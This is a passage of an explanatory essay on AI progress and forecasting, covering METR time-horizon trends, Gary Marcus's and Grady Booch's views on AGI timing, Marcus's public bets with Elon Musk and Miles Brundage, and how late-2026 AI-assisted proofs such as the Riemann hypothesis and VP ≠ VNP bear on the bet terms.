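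In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in less than two years.

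The growth rate seems robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the present rate, however, models' horizons would grow by that factor in a little over four months.

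However, multiplying a time horizon by the same factor can mean different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth was easy for this reason, but the objection is weaker now that horizons are well past half an hour.

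A bigger problem is that METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that forecasters derive from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% chance of success, the forecasters' horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. But Naam found that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap was widening.

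METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is how they are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check for success immediately. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one.

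*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When the researchers asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers still expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they plan to repeat the test with better models.

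This fits Marcus's prediction about where models would struggle, and it gives Booch a reason to keep doubting that AGI is here. It is harder to reconcile with AGI being several generations away. Booch expected astonishing progress in machine reasoning over a few decades, and much of it came in less than four years. AGI Society notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

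AI may also be speeding up discovery, which neither man allowed for in 2023. A METR study mentioned by Newsroom America suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If basic discoveries also came twice as fast, seven of them would take about 52 years, rather than 105 at a rate of one every 15 years. But improvements to existing methods are easier to check than new ideas, so the effect on discoveries could be much smaller. Marcus also has a separate reason to expect delay. In 2023 he predicted that within five years a substantial share of the field's effort would go into alternatives to LLMs. In Dubai, with about a year left, he complained that venture capital had kept research confined to LLMs.

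### A society that isn't ready

The timing matters to both men partly because they think society is unprepared for AGI. If Booch's slower forecast is right, society will have longer to prepare. In the dialogue, Booch asked whether people would treat AGIs as slaves and whether AGI would further divide rich and poor. He wrote that technologists should be only one voice in answering such questions, and Marcus agreed.

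Marcus's fears have since become more practical. After Astra's release, he worried that it seemed harder to monitor than earlier models, and wrote, "I doubt the world is ready." In Dubai he said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, should not be the one to decide whether a new model is safe. Anadolu Ajansı reports that he called for international regulation modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can go on sale.

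Booch is concerned about society, but he does not believe AI will cause human extinction. The organisers of a debate between him and Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, announced that Leahy would argue that AI could threaten humanity's existence and that Booch would argue the opposite.

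## What bets on AGI have they made, and how do those bets stand?

Marcus likes to bet money, with written conditions and a deadline, because he wants forecasters to stand by their predictions. Booch seems to have made only one bet about AGI, with a pizza as the stake.

In their 2023 dialogue, Booch wrote that if AGI came soon after all, he would buy Marcus an extra-large pizza with ham and pineapple, and they could share it on the beach "as we watch the fall of civilization". Marcus turned this into a bet at the end of the conversation. Once software can handle Booch's examples of a shipyard crane, a New York shopping trip and an unfamiliar kitchen, "one of us will owe the other a pizza". Neither of them set a date or said who would pay. Presumably Booch pays if it happens within the 75 years that Marcus allowed. The bet could therefore run until 2098, beyond either man's likely lifetime.

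### The offer to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk tweeted about the year 2029: "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." The tweet appears in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. To settle the matter, Marcus adapted five tasks that he and Ernest Davis had written for a forecasting site:

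- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- cook competently in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a non-expert
- convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general".

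The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the $100,000, and other supporters soon brought the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) mentions Kelly and Ben Goertzel among those who took an interest, but not Booch. There is no sign that Booch put money into the pool or commented on any of Marcus's bets.

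Musk does not seem to have replied, although many forecasters thought he would win. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (June 2022) looked at predictions for the five tasks on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and concluded that anyone else with $500,000 could expect to make money by taking Musk's side.

In April 2024 Musk made a bolder forecast, that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus told Musk in another open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't answer that one either, but this time his silence means little, because the terms favored Marcus and Hankejh. Marcus explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that they could win by finding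 one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. He added that in Musk's place he would not have taken the bet.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in October 2024. On 30 December 2024, they published a list of ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

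These odds favor Brundage only if he is more than about 91% confident that AI will succeed. If *p* is the probability of success, he breaks even when his expected gain, 2,000*p*, equals his expected loss, 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 10/11. At 95% he would expect to gain $900, but at 80% he would expect to lose $2,400. Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser's actual loss is the choice of charity. The break-even point is still 91% if Brundage would otherwise have given his $20,000 to a charity of his own choosing.

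The bet is a good one for Marcus if his chance of losing is below 91%, so we can infer almost nothing about what he expects from his accepting it. He and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. An early forecast by 54 people on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet by assessing whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost. The suggested budget is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. An AI can therefore pass a task it has never attempted. Its designers may adapt it somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

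| Task | How the judges could test it | Does it depend on taste? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Questions about the film | A little |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | Questions about the novel | A little |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality, with no invented facts | Fact-checking and reading | Partly |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Results in the games | No |
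| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Checking citations, and lawyers' opinions | Partly |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Testing, or mathematical proof | Very little |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Reading | Yes |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Reading | Yes |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Scientists' opinions | Largely |
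| Convert published proofs into checkable form | A proof checker | No |

Brundage wins only if AI passes at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require work that could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI must pass at least one of those. Very few people could, so that part of the bet requires more than ordinary human ability. The bet is less demanding than Marcus's offer to Musk in that it leaves out cooking and all other physical work, so an AI could pass all ten tasks without settling the pizza bet.

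### How close is AI to the ten tasks?

On 3 September 2026, in his post on GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That was defensible if he meant that nobody had demonstrated success under the exact terms. But the terms concern what is feasible, and by that standard Astra's best results on ARC-AGI-3 had already brought it close to the video-game task. Still, "almost any new video game" would include fast 3D games that require real-time reactions.

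The strongest challenge to Marcus's statement came in November, from mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula comes within 40,000 of the exact count. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the count's upper limit. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

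On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general version of it. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. It is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

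Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that just before the announcement of the proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in about 2035. In July they had expected one in the 2040s.

The bet requires a discovery to come "with little or no human involvement", so the outcome depends on how much of the work Alpöge did. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it alone. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he set out to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. He then steered Claude to the right version of the full problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and credits it with a crucial step that he expected to astonish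 other mathematicians. Choosing the approach is a large part of a discovery, so Marcus is right that this one doesn't meet the terms.

Marcus also compared the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and had little effect on anything else. He pointed out that Claude had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. Few other fields have anything like them. That is a good reason to doubt that medicine will progress as fast, but the comparison with Deep Blue is unfair, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people have used Claude models for many other kinds of work, including most of the Bun rewrite.

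### VP ≠ VNP

The day after Marcus's post, Anthropic published a proof that involved much less human help. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that some expressions cannot be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. His conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP.

The conjecture is hard to prove because a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut for a calculation, including those nobody has thought of. For example, the determinant of a 20-by-20 grid of numbers is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion terms, half of them with minus signs, but a shortcut lets a computer find it in a few thousand steps. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs, and nobody had found a comparable shortcut for it.

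Anthropic says an internal Claude model discovered a proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof, also with a formal version, about four hours later.

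If Anthropic's account is right, Claude's proof meets, or very nearly meets, the condition about human involvement. Somebody presumably chose the problem, but scientists often work on problems posed by others. The judges would still have to decide whether a theorem can be a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, given that there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and whether this one shifts a paradigm. Comments from experts quoted by 张 support both sides. Tom Gur of Cambridge said the proof went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, though it remains to be seen how widely the new ones apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP itself would still need new methods.

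De Toffoli and Duede make a more basic objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that AI's proofs fail this test. If the judges agree, the Riemann proof won't count as a paradigm shift until somebody extracts an idea from its 17.4 million lines. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon. The objection is weaker against the VP ≠ VNP proof, which Claude also explained in a paper of ordinary length. That proof is the closest AI has publicly come to the ninth task, and a sympathetic panel could reasonably accept it.

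### Converting published proofs

The tenth task requires an AI to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into formal proofs, and it fails if it gets even one wrong. This is harder than it sounds because published proofs leave out many steps that experts can supply for themselves. A phrase like "the other case is similar" may take hundreds of lines in Lean. The original terms covered arbitrary proofs, but after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited the test to papers that rely on results already in formal libraries or that need only a small amount of extra reading. The exact number of extra pages was still "TBA".

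That is a strict standard. If failures were independent, an AI that succeeded on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, and one that succeeded on 99% would have an 82% chance.

In February 2026, *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still described converting whole textbooks and research papers as "largely unaddressed", because an AI had to keep many files consistent and make the whole project work. In November, Claude did this for its VP ≠ VNP paper, producing about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Other AI systems have converted whole textbooks and a few computer science papers. But Claude was working from its own proof and may have known what its paper left out, which would be much harder with someone else's paper. Nobody appears to have run the 20-paper test, but AI will probably be able to pass it in the year that remains.

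### Ten thousand lines without a bug

Programmers now use AI to write far more than 10,000 lines at a time, so length is no longer the difficulty. The Bun rewrite was over fifty times as long, but Claude worked from an existing program rather than a description in ordinary language. Another project had much stronger guarantees of correctness. According to Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial programs. They wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days, work that was estimated to take five or six months without AI. Claude handled the repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, so this isn't what the bet describes either.

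The bug-free code task still looks unmet. Brundage might argue that the Lean version of VP ≠ VNP meets it, with 73,000 lines of bug-free code, but a proof has an exact specification and most programs don't. For example, a hairdresser who asks an AI for a booking system may not say what should happen when two customers choose the last free slot at the same moment. If both get it, the hairdresser will call that a bug, even though nothing in the request ruled it out. To pass, an AI has to reliably notice such gaps throughout a long program and either ask about them or guess correctly.

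### Who is likely to win?

If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, which seems likely because opinions about literature differ so much, Brundage would need all eight of the other tasks, including bug-free code, a great discovery, and obituaries and legal briefs with nothing made up. The successes so far also belong to different systems, as AGI Society pointed out in September about Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof. Marcus is still more likely to win, though less so than before November.

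Marcus's offer to Musk looks worse for him than the Brundage bet. The two share four tasks, but under the offer to Musk, AI needs to complete only three of the original five and has two more years to do it. The films, the novels and the proofs would be enough. On the same Metaculus page, the forecast was 96% that more than two of the five would be completed before 2030. The rule about a single system makes reaching three somewhat harder. Musk ignored the offer, which may have saved Marcus from losing.

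### Are such bets worth making?

Wadhwa and Marcus argued that the point of a public bet is to make people who promote AI "stand by their claims". They thought Musk's optimism misled the public and drew attention away from the faults of existing AI. A bet also helps by forcing both sides to say what they mean by AGI, which is a vague term. Marcus could answer Jensen Huang's claim about AGI with tasks that he had published almost two years earlier and that someone much more optimistic had agreed to.

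But bets are a poor measure of a forecaster's skill. The one with Brundage shows only that Marcus put AI's chances below 91%. The offer to Musk was at even money, so it is more informative. If the forecasters on Metaculus were right, Marcus was badly overconfident, and his critics can fairly hold that against him even though he never had to pay. A probability for each task would have revealed much more about what he believed. He came closer to this with a forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. By his own later count, no system had solved any of them.

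Refusing a bet also proves little. Wadhwa and Marcus admitted that half a million dollars was "chump change" to Musk, who had little to gain by winning and could have looked foolish if he lost.

Booch has avoided all these difficulties by never naming a year. He can't be accused of getting a date wrong, but this also means a bet can't show whether he was right.
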